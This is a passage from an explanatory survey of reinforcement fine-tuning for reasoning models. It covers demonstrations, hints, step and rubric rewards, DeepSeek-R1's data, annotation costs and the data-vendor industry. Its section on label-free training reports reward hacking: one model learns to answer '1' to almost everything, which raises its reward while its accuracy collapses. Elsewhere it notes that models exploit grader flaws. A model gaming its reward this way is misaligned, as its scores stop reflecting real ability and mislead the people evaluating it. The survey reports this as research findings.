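| GRPO, answers only, plus the 128 problems in every step | 40.6 | 54.8 |
| CHORD | 37.6 | 55.2 |
| LUFFY | 37.9 | 55.9 |
| HPT | 38.8 | 58.1 |
| ReLIFT | 40.5 | 56.7 |
| FEST-DPO | 42.0 | 60.1 |
| FEST-GRPO | 42.4 | 61.1 |

FEST needed all three of its components. Accuracy was 39.9 without the on-policy signal and 37.3 without the decay. Without the supervised signal, training collapsed and accuracy was 28.8.

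The gain over plain GRPO is modest. With two other random draws of 128 solutions, FEST-GRPO scored 41.3 and 41.2, so the 42.4 came from a lucky draw and the benefit is probably closer to 2 points. Yan and colleagues had also raised plain GRPO's learning rate, which made it a stronger baseline than in earlier studies. With that change alone, it matched ReLIFT trained on the full set of worked solutions. Some of the reported advantages of mixing demonstrations into RFT may reflect badly tuned baselines.

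FEST used tens of thousands of final answers, so it isn't strictly a method for small data sets. It shows that a few worked solutions can help even when final answers are plentiful. The starting model was small and did not already reason at length. It could solve many of the problems, so the experiment doesn't test the case where every attempt fails.

### Hints that fade

Worked solutions can also serve as hints. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) let the model try each problem without help in the first pass through the data. If every attempt fails, they give it the first part of a worked solution along with the problem in the next pass. For the pen problem, the hint might be "Twelve pens are four packs". The hint gets longer after another failure and shorter after a success.

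The model still attempts the problem without the hint in every pass, and GRPO trains on those attempts. If an attempt with the hint scores higher than all of those without it, the method also runs SFT on that attempt, with the hint removed from the prompt. The model therefore learns from a solution it wrote itself and doesn't come to depend on hints.

Suppose the success rate is 1 in 1,000 without a hint and 25% with one. Four attempts of each kind produce at least one success with probability

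$$1 - 0.999^4 \times 0.75^4 \approx 0.68$$

compared with 0.008 for eight attempts without hints. In a simplified model with two possible responses, Phan and colleagues prove that the expected training time grows at least in proportion to 1/*p* without hints, where *p* is the initial success rate, but at most in proportion to log(1/*p*) with good ones. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million would then make training without hints at least 1,000 times as long, while the limit for training with hints would only double.

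They trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems with reference solutions. Its average over four maths tests was 16.1 before training, 19.7 after plain GRPO and 26.8 with fading hints. The best of six other methods that use solutions or hints reached 21.8. The run had only three passes, so under the method's rule a hint could only be half the solution or all of it, and the experiment hardly tested gradual withdrawal. The average on three tests outside maths rose from 28.3 to 32.2. But the final score on one of them, GPQA Diamond, was 14.7, below the 25% expected from guessing, so answer format probably affected that average.

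When the hint always contained the full solution, the model quickly earned high rewards by copying the answer, but it did much worse on problems without a hint. In a simulation where some reference solutions contained errors, copying them directly reached 12.8% on hard problems, while fading hints reached 99.5% because the method kept only attempts that ended in a right answer.

### Rewarding expert steps

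Worked solutions can also supply a reward for each step. Jiang and colleagues describe SRL (Deng and colleagues, 2025), a method that breaks an expert's solution into steps and rewards the model's attempt in proportion to how well it matches them. An attempt can then earn some reward even if its final answer is wrong.

Suppose all 8 rollouts fail, but two match half of the expert's steps and six match a quarter. If the reward is the share of matching steps, GRPO's formula gives the better two an advantage of +1.73 each and the others −0.58, the same as if two had been right and six wrong. However, this reward penalises valid solutions that take a different route from the expert's, much as SFT does. An attempt at the pen problem that begins with the price of one pen would earn less reward because it matches fewer steps.

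### Should a grader check steps or outcomes?

Research on rewarding steps predates reasoning models. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in grade-school maths. Both produced about equally accurate final answers, but getting the reasoning right as well required step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Lightman and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder competition problems. They used their reward models to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so this is only indirect evidence about RFT.

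Grading each step should help more on long problems. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole solution right once in 1,024 attempts on average. Grading each step gives a mixture of right and wrong marks from the start.

Later results suggest that step rewards are most useful for getting started. Sun and colleagues gave partial credit for test cases, which works much like credit for steps. This made learning possible but produced almost no complete programs by itself. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model learned to produce mostly valid steps from outcome rewards alone, because it already had some successes to learn from. Graded rewards can also fail. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* reports that the failure on two-step programs was not specific to right-or-wrong rewards,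 although the experiments did not include a learned model that grades steps.

### Choosing what data to add

Qu proposes two measurements before training. The first is how often the starting model produces a complete solution in many attempts. The second is how well it performs each step on its own, given correct earlier steps. Together with a check for missing facts, they suggest what data to collect:

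| Starting model | Data to add |
|---|---|
| Sometimes solves the problems, with sound reasoning | Answer-only labels |
| Performs the steps but almost never completes a solution | A few worked solutions, hints, or rewards for steps |
| Fails at some of the steps themselves | More worked solutions or exercises for those steps |
| Lacks facts that the task depends on | Text or worked solutions that state the facts, or reference documents in the prompt |

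Which of the first two rows applies depends on the rollout budget. At a success rate of 10%, more than half of groups of 8 provide a signal, so answers alone will often be enough. At 1 in 1,000, a few demonstrations could save a lot of computation. Small SFT sets such as s1's have also worked when the starting model already had most of the knowledge it needed.

A model may instead fail because it lacks a fact, such as the correct dose of a drug that came onto the market after its pretraining. It would rarely guess the dose, and a correct guess would teach it only that number. A worked solution can state the dose, but 128 solutions cover only the drugs they mention. None of the methods above was tested on facts the model lacked. The closest evidence is the study of hospital payment codes, in which the final result depended largely on SFT.

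## How much expert annotation does reinforcement fine-tuning replace?

Experts may have to write out facts that a model lacks, but RFT could save them from writing out most other reasoning. The best-known evidence is the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, which DeepSeek released in January 2025 and published in Nature later that year. The company trained one model, R1-Zero, without any worked solutions, and then trained a second, R1, with many.

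### What R1-Zero learned from answers

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO on maths, programming, science and logic problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. DeepSeek rewarded each rollout for a correct result and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody showed it how to check its work, yet words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), which covers the Nature version, contrasts this reward with teaching a model to follow "human-selected reasoning examples".

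DeepSeek still relied on a lot of human work. It lists about 80,000 reasoning problems with results that a program can check. The maths problems came from exams and competitions, so other people had already written and solved them. For 7,655 programming problems, a model wrote candidate tests, and the team kept the tests that accepted correct programs and caught faulty ones. The team left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check.

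The base model's pretraining data also contained a great deal of reasoning, including web pages with answers by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore shows that a strong base model doesn't need worked solutions during fine-tuning, but not that a model can learn to reason without ever being trained on any.

### What the full R1 used

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make a more usable model, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated SFT and reinforcement learning, using this data:

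| Data | Amount | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| First solutions for SFT | Thousands | R1-Zero wrote them, people rewrote some in a conversational style, a model imitated that style for the rest, and people checked the results |
| Reasoning solutions for SFT | About 600,000 | An intermediate version of R1 wrote them, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones |
| Other responses for SFT | About 200,000 | Partly reused from DeepSeek-V3's training data |
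| Comparisons of two responses, for a helpfulness grader | 66,000 | DeepSeek-V3 judged which was better |
| Responses marked safe or unsafe, for a safety grader | 106,000 | Models wrote the responses |

Human annotators shaped the style of R1's reasoning and checked outputs, but models wrote nearly all the reasoning. The scores after each stage suggest what this work achieved. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers one model's responses to another's.

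| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| SFT on the first solutions | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| SFT on 800,000 responses | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The extra data used to train R1 mainly made it more useful to people than R1-Zero. R1 follows instructions far better and gives responses that judges prefer, but it is hardly better at competition maths and is worse on GPQA's science questions. DeepSeek says that where it had no reliable reward, it used human annotation to create supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

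### Why distillation did better on smaller models

DeepSeek trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of RFT on maths, programming and science problems, and another with only SFT on R1's 800,000 responses.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on R1's responses | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

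The likely reason is that RFT can only reinforce reasoning the model produces itself, while R1's responses contain reasoning from a much larger model. DeepSeek's first attempts at RFT with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME results, because the models started repeating themselves as their responses got longer.

The amount of data can't fully explain distillation's advantage over RFT. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), SFT on one R1 solution to each of 920 past AIME problems beat published RFT models with the same 32-billion-parameter base, although about 15% of the solutions were wrong. But the advantage isn't always large. In the average scores reported in *Scale or Reason?* (2025), distillation led by 13 points in DeepSeek's experiment (71.6 against 58.5) but by only 2 in Mistral's with a 24-billion-parameter model (60.7 against 58.9).

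Distillation still depends on answer labels. DeepSeek used them to train the teacher and to filter its solutions, but the smaller model's developer doesn't have to collect the labels again.

### Which expert work disappears?

Adapting a model to an expert task involves at least five kinds of work, and RFT reliably removes only one:

| Work | With RFT |
|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Still necessary, and they must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model |
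| Giving answers | Usually necessary, unless a program can check a result without one |
| Writing reasoning | Unnecessary if the model already succeeds often enough |
| Designing a grader | More demanding, because the model will exploit its flaws |
| Checking results | Still necessary, with extra checks for reward hacking |

Suppose a specialist needs 30 minutes to write a worked solution to a problem but only 3 minutes to give the answer. For 200 problems, the worked solutions would take 100 hours and the answers would take 10.

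Both methods also need a held-out test, here 100 more problems with answers only. SFT needs a simple answer checker for that test, while RFT needs a more robust grader. The specialist also reads 50 responses after SFT and 100 after RFT, at 6 minutes each. All the times in the table are assumptions:

| Hours of expert time | SFT on expert solutions | SFT on model-written solutions | RFT |
|---|---|---|---|
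| Training labels | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Held-out test | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Answer checker or grader | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Reading responses | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 112 | 22 | 40 |

RFT saves 72 hours of expert time, or 64% of the total. If only the training labels are counted, it saves 90%. It saves 27 minutes per problem but requires 18 extra hours of fixed work, so it saves time overall only with more than 40 problems. With only a few dozen examples, writing the solutions may take no longer than building a good grader.

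Rollouts also cost money. Fifty passes over the 200 problems, with 8 rollouts per problem in each pass, produce 80,000 rollouts. At 5,000 tokens per rollout and an assumed 5 dollars per million tokens for generation and training, they would cost 2,000 dollars. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys. At that rate, the 72 hours saved are worth 28,800 dollars, so compute would be a minor expense unless the model is very large or needs many runs.

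The estimate depends most on the assumed 3 minutes per answer. This is realistic if the answer is already on file, as in OpenAI's gene demonstration. But a lawyer working through a new case may need 25 minutes to reach a conclusion and only 5 more to write down the reasoning. The 200 answers would then take 83 hours, and the 17 hours saved on training labels would not cover the extra fixed work. Checking that independent experts agree, as OpenAI recommends, would at least double the time spent on answers.

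The comparison also assumes that 200 answers improve the model as much as 200 solutions, which is unlikely if the model almost never solves the problems.

### SFT without expert reasoning

SFT on model-written solutions requires the least work from experts of the options in the table, because it needs the same answers as RFT but a simpler checker. For example, Hou and colleagues let Qwen3-14B attempt each problem up to 128 times to get one correct solution.

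Choosing between SFT and RFT is therefore separate from choosing who writes the reasoning. Comparing SFT on expert-written data with answer-only RFT changes both the training method and the source of the labels, so it can't show which one caused a difference in results.

Filtering solutions by their final answer works only if some model can solve the problems, and it keeps faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. An expert can catch this by reading a sample of the kept solutions, which takes much less work than writing them all.

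### Graders that need no answers

Some results are easier to check than to produce. Filling in a Sudoku grid can be hard, but a short program can check a completed grid without knowing the solution. In such cases, one grading program can replace any number of reference answers.

*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write the graders as well. Starting from about 100 keywords, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs that generate reasoning puzzles and check the answers. Automatic screening left 418 puzzle types, which supplied 16,000 training problems. RFT on these problems raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 65.9 to 75.2 on BIG-Bench Hard and from 9.8 to 14.0 on AIME 2024. Part of the BIG-Bench Hard gain may come from the puzzles' similarity to the test, because the team drew some of the keywords from that benchmark's problems.

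The method needs almost no human labels, but it works only where code can check whether an answer is correct. He and colleagues removed topics that didn't suit such checks. Most medical and legal advice wouldn't suit them either.

### Rubrics for open-ended tasks

Where a good response can take many forms, experts can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a judge model to apply. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion *j* a weight *w*ⱼ and let *c*ⱼ be 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. One of their two rewards is

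$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In one of their examples, a patient has severe acidosis and the model is asked how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (weight 1 each), three important ones (0.7 each), an optional one (0.3) and one for avoiding a known mistake (0.9), for a total of 5.3. A response that recommends 780 could still earn 1 for the formula and 0.7 for using the patient's data, for a reward of 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32.

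GRPO would push the model away from this response if other rollouts for the same question recommended the safe dose. If they all recommended 780, training would reinforce whichever response presented that dangerous advice best. The other reward has no fixed weights. Instead, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues tested this second reward on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

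| Training | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| RFT, judge rates the response without a rubric | 23.9 |
| RFT, judge compares the response with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| RFT, model-written rubrics without reference answers | 32.0 |
| RFT, physician-written rubrics | 34.8 |
| RFT, model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9 |

RFT with rubrics did much better than SFT with expert answers. However, the test also used rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini graded both the training rollouts and the test responses. A model that had learned to produce responses GPT-4o-mini grades highly would therefore also score well on the test.

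The physicians' rubrics gave no advantage over rubrics that a model derived from reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial, because rubrics written without reference answers did worse. Their results make this less certain, since rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2, almost the same as the 34.8 with the physicians' rubrics.

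At 7.5 criteria per problem and 2 minutes per criterion, experts would need 50 hours to write rubrics for 200 problems, half as long as writing the solutions. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the cost of writing medical rubrics by hand prohibitive. The judge is cheap by comparison. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a judge cost of about 12 dollars for a run on about 320 prompts with expert-curated criteria. That run raised the score of the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, only from 0.756 to 0.795 on 81 test prompts, which the researchers also used to choose the checkpoint.

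One way to save expert time is to write a single rubric for a whole task. For *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. They turned the explanations into four criteria, then trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite queries using a reward that combined these criteria with a measure of search quality. Rewards differed within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% under a right-or-wrong reward. The share of relevant results in the top three improved by up to 6%.

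The search measure relied on known answers to about 79,000 training questions, so this doesn't mean that 100 expert judgements were enough by themselves. The training questions also came from a general collection, not from finance, the field Bansal and colleagues had in mind.

### Training without labels

Some researchers have tried to train models without reference answers too. The most common method is majority voting, which treats the most frequent answer among a model's rollouts as correct and rewards every rollout that agrees with it. This works if the right answer is usually the most frequent one, even if the model gives it less than half the time.

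If the most common answer is wrong, voting makes the model worse. Suppose the right answer is 12, but five of eight rollouts answer 14, two answer 12 and one answers 9. GRPO gives the five rollouts that answered 14 an advantage of +0.77 and the other three −1.29, so the right answer becomes less likely and 14 becomes even more likely to win the next vote.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes an extreme case in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered "1" to almost every problem by the end of training. Giving the same answer in all its rollouts raised the training reward from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems for which "1" was correct.

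Wrong votes seem to be the main cause of such failures. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training on majority votes helped at first and then quickly made the model worse. Removing the wrong votes kept training stable, but identifying them requires already having the answers. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second round of voting with more varied attempts and reports better accuracy than ordinary majority voting on eight tests.

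Small training sets may be safer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Its explanation is that rewarding an answer to one problem can make the same answer more likely on others. But *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) treats when label-free training works as an open question.

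Experiments that use voting as the reward also need a control with random rewards, because random rewards produced most of the gain that voting did in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Label-free training still needs some labelled problems for testing. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) detects reward hacking by comparing the voting reward with the true reward, which requires reference answers.

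### What laboratories buy from experts

Mercor's revenue growth suggests that RFT has not made expert annotation unnecessary. The company, which hires professionals to produce training data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% came from developers of foundation models, and Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. The Information obtained a financial document containing these figures, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). The article names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's main customers.

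Some annotation projects collect both solutions and grading criteria. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a writer who joined a Mercor project where hundreds of people wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took several hours. The answers can be used for SFT and the lists for RFT, but the workers didn't know which AI company they were working for or how it would use the data.

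Demand is also growing for training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can attempt a task and a program can check the result. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, describes a shift from labelling towards tasks, environments and graders. A record of a complete task done across several software tools can sell for about 10,000 yuan. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds such environments, as Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*.

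It is unclear how much of the money goes to each kind of data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about 500 million dollars a year with American data companies, but gives no separate figure for environments. Rising sales also don't show that each new skill takes as much expert work as before, because laboratories are training models on many more tasks.

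Experts do not write all the data sold as expert work. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes Chinese orders that passed through several subcontractors, in which only the first 5% of the data was carefully annotated and the rest was padding. Some sellers put experts' names on data the experts had not produced. Buyers now train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and permanently drop the supplier if it does not.
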